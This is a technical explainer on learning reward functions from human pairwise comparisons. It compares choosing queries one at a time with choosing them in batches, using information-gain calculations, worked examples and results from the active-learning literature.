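# Learning a reward function from human comparisons: asking one question at a time or in batches

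## What does a comparison reveal, and how is the next one chosen?

Preference-based reward learning is a way of finding out what a person wants from a machine. A program, called the learner, shows the person two behaviours and asks which is better. From the answers it estimates a reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a score, and engineers can then train a robot or a language model to score well. Answering each question, or query, takes time and attention, so much of the research is about which queries to ask. The learner can choose each query based on all earlier answers, or it can choose a batch of, say, ten and revise its estimate only after all ten are answered.

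A post by the Stanford AI Lab gives a typical query. The viewer sees a pink car moving along a road and two trajectories (paths over time) for an orange car on the same road. The viewer then chooses which trajectory they would rather follow, given what the pink car does.

Scores are an alternative, but few people could watch a robot grasp an object and rate it from 0 to 10 with any precision, as the same post points out. Demonstrations are also difficult, because even experts struggle to steer a robot arm with many joints, and people's own behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite an earlier finding that people expect to want a self-driving car that drives like them but prefer a more defensive one. A comparison only requires the person to recognise the better option, but it reveals little. A choice between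 two options carries at most one bit, so twenty answers can at best single out one candidate among about a million equally likely ones, and only if every query splits the remaining candidates evenly and every answer is correct.

### The score and the answer

The usual model is a weighted sum. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, write the reward of a trajectory ξ as

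R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is a short list of numbers that describe the trajectory, its features, and w holds one weight per feature. Their driving task has four features: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other vehicle. Basu and colleagues used seven, among them a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing. The learner can compute the features of any trajectory. It does not know the weights.

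Someone has to choose the features, usually by hand, and this is the weakest part of the set-up. If a passenger cares about how sharply the car brakes and no feature records braking, no number of comparisons will reveal that preference. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, criticize hand-coded features for this limitation and use the comparison data to train a neural network that adds another feature.

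When a person compares trajectories A and B, the answer depends on the difference between their scores, w·ψ, where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference between their features. A linear learner therefore needs only ψ to represent a query. Two queries with very different road scenes are equivalent to the learner if they have the same ψ.

People are inconsistent, above all on close calls, and the standard answer model builds this in:

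P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

Statisticians call this logistic model of paired comparisons the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring option's chance rises to 73% with a score gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 98% with a gap of 4.

If the person never errs, the answer depends only on whether w·ψ is positive or negative. Geometrically, w is an arrow from the origin, and each answer shows which side of a plane perpendicular to ψ it lies on. Doubling every weight doesn't change the sign of w·ψ, so no number of these answers can distinguish w from 2w. They determine the direction of w, meaning the ratios between the weights, but not its length, so Biyik and colleagues restrict w to a length of at most 1.

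In the logistic model, the length of w matters because a longer w widens every score gap and so describes a more consistent person. Basu and colleagues represent consistency with a separate number, a rationality coefficient β that multiplies the scores and is infinite in the noiseless case. In a pilot with a few real users, they estimated β at about 1.6 for plain comparisons, so people would choose an option that scores one unit higher about 83% of the time.

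The same equation underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the reward is linear in the features that a language model computes from a prompt and response, estimating w is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, compared with four or seven for a car. In practice, developers also train the network that produces the features, so the linear model is only approximate.

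### Learning from one answer

The learner keeps a posterior, a set of probabilities over possible weights given the answers so far. Bayes' rule revises it after each answer:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · p(w)

The update multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

In a made-up example, a passenger is either "hurried", with w = (1, 0), and cares only about speed, or "cautious", with w = (0, 1), and cares only about distance from the other car. The learner starts at 50% for each. It shows a trajectory A that is two units faster than B and passes two units closer, so ψ = (2, −2). A hurried passenger would choose A with probability 0.88, and a cautious one with probability 0.12. The passenger chooses A. Multiplying these probabilities by the starting 50% gives 0.44 and 0.06, which rescale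 to 88% for hurried and 12% for cautious. The cautious candidate keeps some probability because a cautious passenger might choose A by mistake. A second answer of the same kind would raise the hurried candidate to 98%.

Real weights vary continuously, and the posterior has no convenient formula. Biyik and colleagues represent it with 1,000 sample weight vectors, which they draw using a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time among probable weights. The learner has to draw a new set whenever the posterior changes. This resampling and the search for the next query are the two main recurring computations.

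### Scoring a query before asking it

To choose the next query, the learner uses an acquisition function, which scores each query by how much the learner is likely to learn from it. The most important one here is information gain, the expected reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about w after the query is answered. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, written H, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The use of information gain goes back to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments.

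Taken literally, the definition is expensive. The learner would have to work out a hypothetical posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer, which for a list of 500,000 two-way queries means a million updates before it asks anything. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by turning the quantity around:

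information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The two forms are equal because the answer provides as much information about the weights as the weights provide about the answer. But computing the second form requires only the current posterior and the entropy of a two-way outcome. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) and applied it to preference pairs as well as classification.

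The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is, given everything learned so far. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if w were known exactly, averaged over the posterior. This remaining unpredictability comes from the person's own inconsistency, and the learner can't gain information from it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) interprets the difference between the two terms as the robot's uncertainty minus the human's. A question scores high only if plausible values of w lead to different answers, each with high probability.

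The hurried and cautious passengers, at 50% each, give these values for three queries (entropies and gain in bits):

| Trajectory A, compared with B | ψ | P(A) if hurried | P(A) if cautious | H(answer) | E[H(answer given w)] | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster, much closer | (2, −2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Slightly faster, slightly closer | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
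| Much faster, much farther away | (2, 2) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The third query is useless because both passengers would like A. The second query's flaw is easier to miss because its answer is just as hard to predict as the answer to the first. A learner that used only the first term would therefore rate these two queries equally, although the first provides about sixty times as much information. In a similar example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot trying to split the range of possible speeds in half asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can tell the difference. Volume removal, an older acquisition function, has a fault of this kind.

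Information gain measures only the value of the next query. Planning the best sequence of queries is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, so learners work greedily, choosing the best next query without planning later ones.

### Two loops

One-at-a-time selection and batch selection follow the same steps but differ in how many queries the learner asks between updates. This number is the batch size k, and one pass through the steps is a round.

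| Step | One at a time (k = 1) | In batches of k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw sample weights from the current posterior | Draw sample weights from the current posterior |
| 2 | Score the candidates and select one query | Score the candidates and select k queries together |
| 3 | Ask it and wait for the answer | Ask all k, of one person or several |
| 4 | Update the posterior on that answer | Update the posterior once, on all k answers |
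| 5 | Go back to step 1 | Go back to step 1 |

Forty answers take forty rounds in the first column and, with k = 10, four rounds in the second. If each answer depends only on w and its own query, updating on ten answers together gives the same posterior as updating on them one at a time, because Bayes' rule simply multiplies in the likelihood of each answer. Any loss from batching comes from step 2, where the learner chooses the later queries in a batch before receiving the answers to the earlier ones. Scoring every possible batch is feasible only for tiny problems, so practical methods use shortcuts to choose k queries that are both informative and different from one another.

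Batches tend to raise the number of answers needed to reach a given accuracy, but they cut the computing time between answers, since the learner samples and searches once per round instead of once per query. How much this saving matters depends on the model. *BatchBALD* (2019), a paper on active learning with neural networks, notes that BALD assumed immediate retraining after each new data point, and that retraining a deep network takes long enough to make this a bottleneck.

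The last is the effort each answer takes, which is easy to leave out because simulated users never tire. This effort varies with the query. In the pilot by Basu and colleagues, the estimate of β rose from 1.6 to 5.65 when each query also asked which feature had decided the person's choice. They suspect this was partly because the algorithm then favoured pairs of trajectories that differed in only a few features. The number of answers may therefore be a poor measure of the person's effort.

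### From single queries to batches

Researchers were choosing comparisons actively well before the driving experiments. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with swarm robots in mind, because an expert who wants a certain behaviour from the whole swarm can hardly write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate what it should do. The algorithm shows one new behaviour at a time, and the expert ranks it against the best so far. On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy (a rule for choosing actions). *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used pairs of short clips that start from the same state and kept a posterior over policies. They found that active choice could need far fewer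 queries than random choice, and that the main disadvantage of rules that look ahead to the effect of an answer is the amount of computation they need.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, composed two new trajectories for each query by optimising over the car's continuous range of possible actions, with volume removal as the acquisition function. In a driving simulator, their method approached the desired reward faster than methods that chose queries passively or did not synthesise them. But each query required its own optimisation, and the person had to wait for it to finish before seeing the next query.

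Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) proposed choosing queries in batches to shorten that wait, in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They argued that the number of queries trades off directly against the time needed to generate each one, and that a learner could accept more queries if each took much less time to generate. Their method selects ten queries per round. They also suggested using batches to learn the preferences of a population, since several people can answer at the same time.

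Bıyık and Sadigh both grouped the queries into batches and changed how they were found, selecting them from a query pool, a fixed set of 500,000 pairs sampled in advance, instead of composing new trajectories. A pool saves time even at k = 1, so comparing their method with the 2017 one does not isolate the effect of batching. The two changes can be made independently, and both ways of finding queries are still in use. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), which learns the objective of a predictive controller from comparisons, tests both selecting pairs from a fixed set and synthesizing new ones, and reports that both can beat random sampling.

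## Why does a batch teach less than the same number of questions asked in turn?

Ten answers usually carry less information if the learner chose all ten queries together than if it chose each one after seeing the previous answer. Part of the loss comes from redundancy, because two queries in a batch may reveal much the same thing. The rest comes from lost adaptivity, because the learner can't use the earlier answers to choose the later queries. Biyik and colleagues mention both problems when they explain why batches are harder to choose than single queries. Better batch design can reduce redundancy but can't restore adaptivity, because the answers the learner would need don't exist when it chooses the batch.

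### Eight possible weights

Suppose that a passenger's reward depends on two features, and that one unknown number θ divides the weight between them:

R = (1 − θ)·φ1 + θ·φ2

The learner knows that θ is 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 or another odd number of sixteenths up to 15/16, and considers these eight values equally likely. Its uncertainty is therefore 3 bits. Now take a query with ψ = (−c, 1 − c), in which option A is worse than B by c on one feature and better by 1 − c on the other. The difference in reward is

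w·ψ = −c(1 − θ) + (1 − c)θ = θ − c

so a passenger who never errs prefers A exactly when θ is greater than c. By changing the two options, the learner can put the threshold c anywhere between 0 and 1.

A learner that asks one query at a time needs only three, because each answer gives a full bit. The first query is at c = 1/2, and its answer leaves four possible values of θ. The second is at 3/4 if θ is in the upper half and at 1/4 if it is in the lower half, which leaves two values, and the third separates those.

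In a batch, three thresholds divide the range into four pieces wherever the learner puts them, and the answers show only which piece contains θ. With four possible outcomes, the answers give at most 2 bits of information. Thresholds at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 reach that maximum and leave two possible values of θ in each piece.

A learner that scores every query separately and takes the top three does worse. The query at c = 1/2 has the highest score, 1 bit. If the pool contains several pairs of trajectories with that ψ, the learner fills the batch with them, and the extra answers repeat the first one.

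| How the learner chooses three queries | Thresholds | Information |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, then the middle of what remains | 3 bits |
| Best possible batch | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 2 bits |
| Three copies of the best single query | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit |

Spreading out the thresholds recovers one of the two missing bits. The other is lost because the thresholds are fixed in advance, and this loss grows with the size of the batch. k thresholds divide the range of θ into k + 1 intervals, so the answers give at most log2(k + 1) bits, compared with k bits from k queries asked in turn. To be certain of θ after a single batch, the learner needs a threshold in each of the seven gaps between neighbouring values, which takes seven queries instead of three. With 1,024 possible values, it would need 1,023 queries instead of ten.

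### How much do the answers overlap?

Adding up the scores of single queries counts shared information more than once. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that the excess is exactly the total correlation of the answers, a measure of how strongly they depend on one another. For the three copies, the separate scores add up to 3 bits and the batch provides 1, so the excess is 2 bits. For the best batch, the outer thresholds score 0.81 bits each and the middle one scores 1 bit, for a total of 2.62 bits, of which 0.62 is excess.

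Even the best batch contains some redundancy. The learner shouldn't simply minimise it, because three queries whose answers are already certain don't overlap but provide no new information.

*BatchBALD* includes a test of how double counting affects learning, using image labels instead of comparisons. The researchers added slightly noisy copies of every image to a set of handwritten digits and trained a neural network on labels collected ten at a time. Choosing the ten images with the highest separate scores gave worse results than choosing at random. Scoring the ten jointly, so that overlap counted only once, avoided the problem. Without the added copies, the network needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy with joint scoring and 120 with separate scoring. Joint scoring in batches of ten also came close to choosing one image at a time, so most of the loss from batching in this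 case came from redundancy. This result may not carry over to learning a single threshold on a line, because a digit classifier has ten classes and thousands of varied images to choose from.

Repeating a question provides some new information if people make errors. If 10% of the answers are wrong at random, the query at c = 1/2 provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits instead of 1. Two answers to that query agree 82% of the time and together provide 0.74 bits, so the repeat adds 0.21 bits. The table compares the repeat with two other choices of second query.

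| Second query, after one at c = 1/2 | No errors | 10% of answers wrong | 30% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same query again | 0 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.10 bits |
| A query at c = 1/4, fixed in advance | 0.50 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.08 bits |
| The best query once the first answer is known | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits |

When 30% of answers are wrong, repeating the first question gives more information than asking a new one at 1/4. Waiting for the first answer before choosing the second question gains only 0.02 bits over repeating the first. A learner therefore loses less by batching when people are inconsistent, though each answer also gives less information.

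*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows a simple two-class problem in which BatchBALD selects nearly identical points where the answers are noisy, even though it scores the batch jointly. The paper treats this as a defect and attributes it to BatchBALD's difficulty separating what the learner doesn't know from randomness in the answers. The 30% column suggests that at least some of this clustering is reasonable, since a second noisy answer to a good question can be worth more than a first answer to a poorer one.

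But these figures assume that errors are independent. Someone who sees the same two trajectories again a minute later will probably remember their choice and repeat it, even if it was a mistake. The repeat then adds no information, and a learner that uses the formula will overvalue it.

### Choosing for answers that have not arrived

The information in a whole batch splits into one term per query. If y1, …, yk are the answers and I stands for information gain, the chain rule states that

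I(y1, …, yk; w) = I(y1; w) + I(y2; w | y1) + … + I(yk; w | y1, …, yk−1)

The vertical bar means "given". Each term is the information that one more answer adds to the earlier answers, averaged over what those earlier answers might be. For the best batch in the eight-value example, with no errors and the thresholds in the order 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, the terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, which add up to 2 bits.

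The halves come from averaging. If θ turns out to be below 1/2, the query at 1/4 gives a full bit, but if θ is above 1/2 the answer at 1/4 is already certain. The query at 3/4 has the opposite pattern:

| Second query | Gain if θ is below 1/2 | Gain if θ is above 1/2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1/4 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| c = 3/4 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

A batch learner has to commit to one row, and the best it can get is an average of 0.5. A sequential learner knows which column it is in and takes the better query there, so it gains 1 bit in either case. In general, if g(q, y) is the gain from query q after earlier answers y,

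max over q of E[g(q, y)] ≤ E[max over q of g(q, y)]

The left side is the highest expected value of a batch learner's next query, and the right side is the expected value of a sequential learner's next query. The inequality always holds because a fixed query can't beat the best query for any particular set of earlier answers y, so it can't beat it on average either. The two sides are equal only when some query is best whatever the earlier answers are.

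*BatchBALD* also concludes in an appendix that choosing one item at a time is ideal, but one step of its argument doesn't hold in general. It claims that a fixed query's gain averaged over the unseen answers is at least as large as its gain given the actual ones. The query at 1/4 is a counterexample because its average gain is 0.5 bits, but its actual gain is 1 bit whenever θ is below 1/2. A fixed query's actual gains average out to exactly the batch figure, so the sequential learner's advantage comes entirely from being able to switch to a different query.

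The inequality also covers only one step. Over a whole budget of queries, the best sequential plan can't be worse than the best batch, since a learner can always ignore the answers and ask the batch's questions in order. But practical sequential learners choose queries greedily, a kind of design that *Parallel Gaussian process surrogate Bayesian inference with noisy likelihood evaluations* (2019) calls "myopic". Planning for the whole budget is a dynamic programming problem in which the learner would have to work backwards from the last query through every possible sequence of answers.

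A greedy learner that asks one question at a time can learn less than one that chooses questions in batches. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two fair coin flips, X and Y, where the goal is to learn whether they differ. Seeing one flip gives no information about this, but seeing both settles it. A greedy learner scores each observation at 0 bits, so its scores give no reason to make either, while a learner that scores observations in pairs gives this pair 1 bit.

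With comparisons, the same trap would arise if an engineer only wanted to know whether a passenger's weights on speed and smoothness had the same sign. It can't arise when the learner wants to know w itself and each answer depends only on w and its own query. Adding queries to a set then never raises the expected value of another query. This property is called submodularity, and Bıyık and colleagues use it to show that greedy choice is never far from the best fixed set.

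### The questions a comparison can't ask

Whether the batch loses a bit in the eight-value example also depends on the kind of question. If the eight values are numbered from 000 to 111 in binary, the learner can ask for each of the three digits. The answers identify θ, and the learner can choose all three questions in advance. *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization* (2015) studies this plan for a target anywhere between 0 and 1, when the questioner can ask whether the target lies in any chosen set. Without noise, the fixed plan is optimal, so adaptive halving has no advantage.

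Noise doesn't change this result as long as the measure is entropy. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) compares questioning several noisy players one after another with questioning them all at once, and finds that the best policy of each kind performs equally well. In both cases, the greatest expected fall in entropy is the sum of the players' channel capacities, as *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) summarises the result. A channel capacity is the most information that one noisy answer can carry, which is 0.53 bits when 10% of answers are wrong.

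Entropy does not reflect one difference, because it does not measure the size of an error. An error in the first binary digit changes the estimate of θ by 1/2, but an error in the third changes it by only 1/8.

Comparisons can't carry out this plan. The middle digit is 1 when θ lies between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1, two separate parts of the range. With a linear reward, θ − c changes sign only once, so each comparison divides the range at a single point. This restriction is why it helps to choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

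The restriction loosens as the number of features grows. Suppose there are d features, every direction of w is equally likely at the start, and the person never errs. The learner can then ask a batch of d queries, one for each feature, in which the options differ only in that feature. The answers reveal the sign of every weight. All 2^d combinations of signs are equally likely, so the batch provides d bits, the most that d queries asked in turn could provide.

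Beyond d queries, the geometry limits the batch. Each answer places w on one side of a plane through the origin, and the number of regions that the planes can make sets a ceiling on the information. Ten queries in turn can provide 10 bits, if a suitable query is always available. For a fixed batch of ten, the ceilings are:

| Number of features | Most regions that ten planes can make | Most information in a batch of ten |
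|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4.3 bits |
| 4 | 260 | 8.0 bits |
| 7 | 932 | 9.9 bits |

These are upper limits, and a real pool may not contain queries that reach them. Still, the eight-value example has only one unknown number, so it makes batching look much worse than it has to be with four or seven features.

### When does updating gain nothing?

Suppose now that the person gives each trajectory a numerical rating instead of comparing two. The reward is still linear, and the rating is r = w·φ + noise, where the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with known variance σ². If the learner's probabilities over w are also Gaussian, their spread is a covariance matrix C, and one rating changes it as follows:

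C_after⁻¹ = C_before⁻¹ + φφᵀ/σ²

The rating r doesn't appear in this formula. It changes the learner's estimate of w, but the remaining uncertainty depends only on which trajectories the person has rated. For example, with a single weight, φ = 1, and a starting variance and noise variance both equal to 1, the variance of w falls to 1/2 after one rating and 1/3 after two, whatever the ratings are.

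The gain g(q, y) is therefore the same for all earlier answers y, so the inequality between batch and sequential learners becomes an equality. A learner that aims to reduce its uncertainty about w can choose a hundred queries before it receives the first rating without losing anything. It still has to avoid redundant queries. In the single-weight case, the first rating provides 0.50 bits and a repeat provides 0.29.

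Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, make the same point about Gaussian processes, a family of models that put probabilities on whole functions and include the linear case. They call such selection rules "open-loop" because they produce the same sequence of experiments whether or not anyone looks at the results. They write that this independence is well known but that its consequence for sequential design is easy to overlook. The independence fails if the learner uses the incoming data to re-estimate the model's settings, such as how quickly the function varies. In their tests on the surface of a sphere, re-estimating these settings every round changed little.

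Jarl and colleagues also found cases where a sequential rule did worse than a plan fixed in advance. On a bounded domain, uncertainty is greatest near the edges, so a learner that always measures at the most uncertain point takes too many measurements there when it can only make a few. They corrected this bias, then improved their reconstructions further by using the current estimate of the function to place more measurements where it changes quickly. So even with Gaussian noise, earlier answers can help choose later queries if the goal is something other than reducing uncertainty evenly.

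### Why do comparisons need updating?

The corresponding quantity for a comparison is its Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the answers changes as w changes. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the logistic answer model:

Fisher information = p(1 − p)·ψψᵀ

where p is the probability that the person prefers option A. The matrix ψψᵀ has the same role as φφᵀ in the rating formula: the answer provides information about w only along the direction of ψ, and more of it when the options differ more. But the constant 1/σ² has become p(1 − p), and p depends on w.

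The query ψ = (2, −2) shows how much this matters. Its value differs greatly between three possible passengers:

| True weights w | Reward difference w·ψ | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

The learner would have to ask the third passenger this question about fourteen times to get as much Fisher information as it gets from one answer by the first passenger. Almost everyone with weights (2, 0) chooses A, so hearing that answer teaches the learner very little.

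A tie is useful only when the two trajectories differ a lot. The plate speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second are nearly tied because they are nearly the same, so ψψᵀ is close to zero, and multiplying it by 0.25 leaves it close to zero. A more useful pair would be a fast ride with hard braking and a slow, smooth one that the person likes equally. To find such a pair, the learner has to know how this person trades speed against smoothness, which is what it is trying to learn.

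A batch learner picks pairs that its current estimate of w rates as nearly equal. The first few answers may change that estimate enough to make the remaining answers easy to predict, but the learner has already committed to those queries. A sequential learner would replace them with pairs that are nearly equal under the new estimate.

Batch methods based on Fisher information add up the information matrices of the queries in a batch and look for the batch whose total has, for example, the largest determinant. This deals well with redundancy, because copies of one query add information along only one direction, so with two features their total has a determinant of zero. But the learner has to calculate every matrix at its current estimate of the reward function, which may be wrong. Liu and colleagues caution that the quality of such local approximations "has not been fully studied" for reward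 models, which are often deep networks.

The formula suggests that updating matters most early on, when the plausible values of w disagree widely and a query that the learner expects to be a tie may really have a reward difference of 4. Later, the same difference might lie between −0.5 and 0.5 for all plausible values of w. The factor p(1 − p) then stays between 0.235 and 0.25, and a comparison behaves almost like a rating with known noise, so a batch should lose little.

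If the logistic model is accurate, frequent updates should help mainly in the first rounds. This conclusion depends on people making mistakes on close calls. If a passenger never made mistakes, frequent updates would keep helping in later rounds, because each new threshold has to fall inside an interval that only the previous answer reveals.

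## How much can be lost by not updating between answers?

The adaptivity gap is the usual measure of the loss from not updating between answers. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define it as the worst-case ratio, over all problems of a given kind, between the performance of the best plan that reacts to answers and that of the best plan fixed in advance. Because it compares the best plan of each type, the gap excludes any loss from choosing a batch badly.

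Adaptive and fixed plans can be compared by how much they learn from the same number of queries or by how many queries they need to reach the same goal, and the two ratios can differ greatly. For a threshold with 1,024 equally likely values and error-free answers, ten queries chosen one at a time give about 2.9 times as much information as the best ten fixed ones, but a fixed plan needs 102 times as many queries as an adaptive one to find the value for certain. The results that show the largest gaps for thresholds compare the number of queries needed.

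### Finding a threshold

Guillory and Bilmes (2010), in *Interactive Submodular Set Cover*, give the general form of this example. A learner has to identify the true hypothesis in a finite set H from error-free answers, using as few queries as possible in the worst case. If 2^m hypotheses lie along a line, with a query between each neighbouring pair, binary search finds the right one in m queries. A fixed plan needs all 2^m − 1 queries, because without any one of them, the hypotheses on either side of it would give identical answers. (Guillory and Bilmes count 2^m, but one of their queries has the same answer under every hypothesis.) The ratio between the two query counts is Ω(|H|/ln|H|), meaning that it grows at least in proportion to that expression. With about a million hypotheses, the fixed plan needs about 50,000 times as many queries.

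The loss is also large on average, not only in the worst case. Golovin and Krause show this in their Theorem 25, which averages over equally likely thresholds. A fixed plan is an order in which to ask n queries, and the learner stops once it has identified the threshold. Identifying it requires asking at least one of the two queries next to it. Whatever the order, the chance that the learner has done so after a quarter of the queries is at most one half. A fixed plan therefore needs at least n/8 queries on average, compared with about log2(n) for binary search, so the ratio is Ω(n/log n). For n = 1,023, that is at least 128 queries on average, compared with ten for binary search.

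Reward learning reduces to this problem when a passenger's reward has two features, or has more but only one trade-off is still unknown, because every comparison is then a threshold query. But the theorems require error-free answers and exact identification, and a reward learner rarely needs the exact weights. Narrowing a trade-off to an eighth of its range takes three queries if they are asked one at a time and seven if they are fixed in advance. Narrowing it to 1/128 takes seven queries one at a time and 127 fixed in advance. The gap is modest for a rough estimate but grows quickly with the precision the engineer wants.

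Both theorems compare updating after every answer with never updating at all. A learner that updates between batches does better than the second of these, because each batch of k thresholds can divide the remaining range by k + 1. For the 1,024 values, with full batches:

| Batch size k | Rounds | Answers | Answers relative to k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
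| 31 | 2 | 62 | 6.2 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 102 |

So even on the problem behind the exponential gap, batches of ten only triple the number of answers needed. The loss is smaller on other problems. Guillory and Bilmes give the example of an advertiser who wants to reach everyone in one of four groups in a social network but doesn't know which group is the target. Three advertisements are enough in the worst case if the advertiser gets feedback after each one, and without feedback the advertiser needs four.

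### Searching for rare items

*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) studies a different task, called active search. The learner tests items one by one or in batches and tries to find as many members of a rare class as it can within a budget of T tests. The main application is drug screening, where a machine can process 96 or more compounds at once.

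In some search problems, the best one-at-a-time plan provably finds on the order of k/log T times as many targets as the best plan with batches of k, where T is the total number of tests allowed. For a given budget, doubling the batch size doubles this factor. The proof constructs a problem with a large group of hidden targets, whose location is encoded in a binary tree. A sequential learner starts at the top, and each result shows which branch to take next. A batch learner has to choose a whole batch before seeing any of its results, so it spends most of its tests on wrong branches and probably runs out of budget before it reaches the targets.

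As in active search, early answers in reward learning show which later questions are worth asking. But reward learning differs more from active search than from learning a threshold. Active search is scored by the number of targets found, whereas a reward learner gets no credit for showing the person good trajectories. The construction also needs items that reveal almost nothing about the trove unless the learner follows the right path. With a linear reward, every comparison gives information about the same few weights, so much less can be hidden. A large neural reward model might come closer to the construction, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

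### Diminishing returns

The more favourable results rest on submodularity, the form of diminishing returns that the expected information from comparisons also has. Formally, a function f of a set of queries is submodular if, for every set A contained in a larger set B and every query e outside B,

f(A with e) − f(A) ≥ f(B with e) − f(B)

In Golovin and Krause's example, f is the area that a group of sensors covers. This f is submodular because one more sensor adds less area when many are already in place. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) describes a 2006 result that, for logistic regression, an approximate score based on Fisher information is also submodular.

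If f is submodular and never falls when the learner adds a query, then repeatedly adding the query that raises f the most gives a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size. Both sets are fixed before any answers arrive, so the guarantee applies within a batch and does not limit how much can be lost by not updating between answers.

Adaptive submodularity extends the idea to plans that react. It requires that the expected gain from a query never rises as actual answers come in, whatever those answers are. This is a stricter condition, and information gain doesn't meet it. In the eight-value example, the query at c = 1/4 has these gains:

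| What the learner knows | Information gain | Expected number of values eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.81 bits | 3 |
| θ is below 1/2 | 1.00 bit | 2 |
| θ is above 1/2 | 0 bits | 0 |

The information gain rises from 0.81 to 1 bit after one of the two answers, which violates adaptive submodularity. A theorem that assumes adaptive submodularity therefore doesn't automatically cover a learner that selects queries by information gain. The number of values eliminated, by contrast, falls after either answer. Golovin and Krause prove that the total probability of the eliminated hypotheses is adaptive submodular in general, and that greedily selecting one query at a time then achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive plan achieves.

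Adaptive submodularity doesn't make it safe to fix the queries in advance either, since Theorem 25 holds even for functions with this property. But Golovin and Krause cite an earlier proof that if each item's outcome is independent of the others, as when sensors fail at random, the best fixed plan keeps at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive one. Answers to comparisons aren't independent in this sense, because they all depend on the same unknown w.

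### What do greedy batches compete with?

Chen and Krause (2013), in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, prove that choosing batches greedily is competitive with the best batch policy on problems with adaptive submodularity. They also find that in some cases batches need only slightly more queries than asking one at a time, which they call surprising.

According to *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019), the proof needs stronger versions of adaptive submodularity and of the rule that answers never reduce the value obtained. Under these conditions, the number of questions that greedy batches need is within a polylogarithmic factor (a power of a logarithm) of the fewest needed by any policy restricted to batches of the same size. The guarantee compares greedy batches only with other batch policies, so if all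 of them need many questions, greedy batches can meet the guarantee and still need many. Chen's later thesis compares the same policy with the best sequential one, but that guarantee weakens polynomially as the batch grows.

Hübotter and colleagues read the 2013 result more generously, citing it as showing that greedy batches are competitive with a fully sequential rule. Chen and Krause's own words, "in some cases", fit the narrower reading better. *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* (2022) says that results of this kind, when applied to active learning, cover "very stylized scenarios" that assume error-free labels, ignore the computation needed to maintain a posterior, or both.

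Esfandiari and colleagues also show that no general theorem can guarantee that fixed-size batches do nearly as well as sequential choice. They randomly divide a collection of items into bags of one, two, four and so on, doubling the size each time. The learner earns a point for each different bag it draws from, and drawing an item reveals every other item in the same bag. A sequential learner can therefore avoid bags it has already seen and score a point with every draw. A batch learner can't do this, and most of its draws come from the few largest bags. With ten bags and 1,023 items, ten sequential draws score ten points, while a single batch of ten scores about 3.7 on average. No other choice of ten items improves that average, because all items look alike beforehand.

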